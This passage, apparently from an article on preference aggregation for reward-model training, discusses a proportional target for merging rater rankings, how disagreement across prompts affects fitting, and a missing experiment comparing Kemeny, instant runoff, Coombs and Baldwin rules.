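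Xiao and colleagues propose a different target for developers who want each group to have a share of the outputs. If a share p(X) of the raters puts X first and a share p(Y) puts Y first, training should treat X as having beaten Y p(X)/(p(X) + p(Y)) of the time. Of the 12 raters who disagreed about length, five put A first, four B and three C. The target is therefore for A to beat B 5/9 of the time, and the fitted rewards correspond to producing A 42% of the time, B 33% and C 25%. Ranking the three by reward gives ABC, which has more pairwise disagreements with those raters than any other ranking. This target makes sense only if the language model divides its outputs in these proportions and later training doesn't push it towards the highest reward.

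Whatever the target, each prompt's merged ranking is only one of thousands of items used to fit the reward model. If the juries for two similar prompts reach opposite results, the model has to compromise between them, just as a pooled fit compromises between raters, even if the merged ranking for every prompt satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Developers could measure how often this happens by keeping some juries' rankings out of training and counting how often the reward model reverses a unanimous preference, or a majority preference that the merging rule preserved.

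### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here compares reward models trained on rankings merged by Kemeny's rule, instant runoff, Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule. Ge and colleagues offer proofs, as do Hollender and Kraiczy. The experiments on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench vary the features but keep the merging method fixed. The "Describe Paris" experiment trained on conflicting preferences, but it tested a correction for duplicates rather than a merging rule.

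Boehmer and colleagues' simulations compare merged rankings, so they can't show whether the differences between the rules would survive training. When disagreement is mostly random, the rules often return similar rankings, and errors in the reward model could easily be larger than the differences between those rankings. A useful experiment would therefore need many prompts on which the rules disagree, the same jury rankings as input to every rule, and separate juries to judge the trained models.
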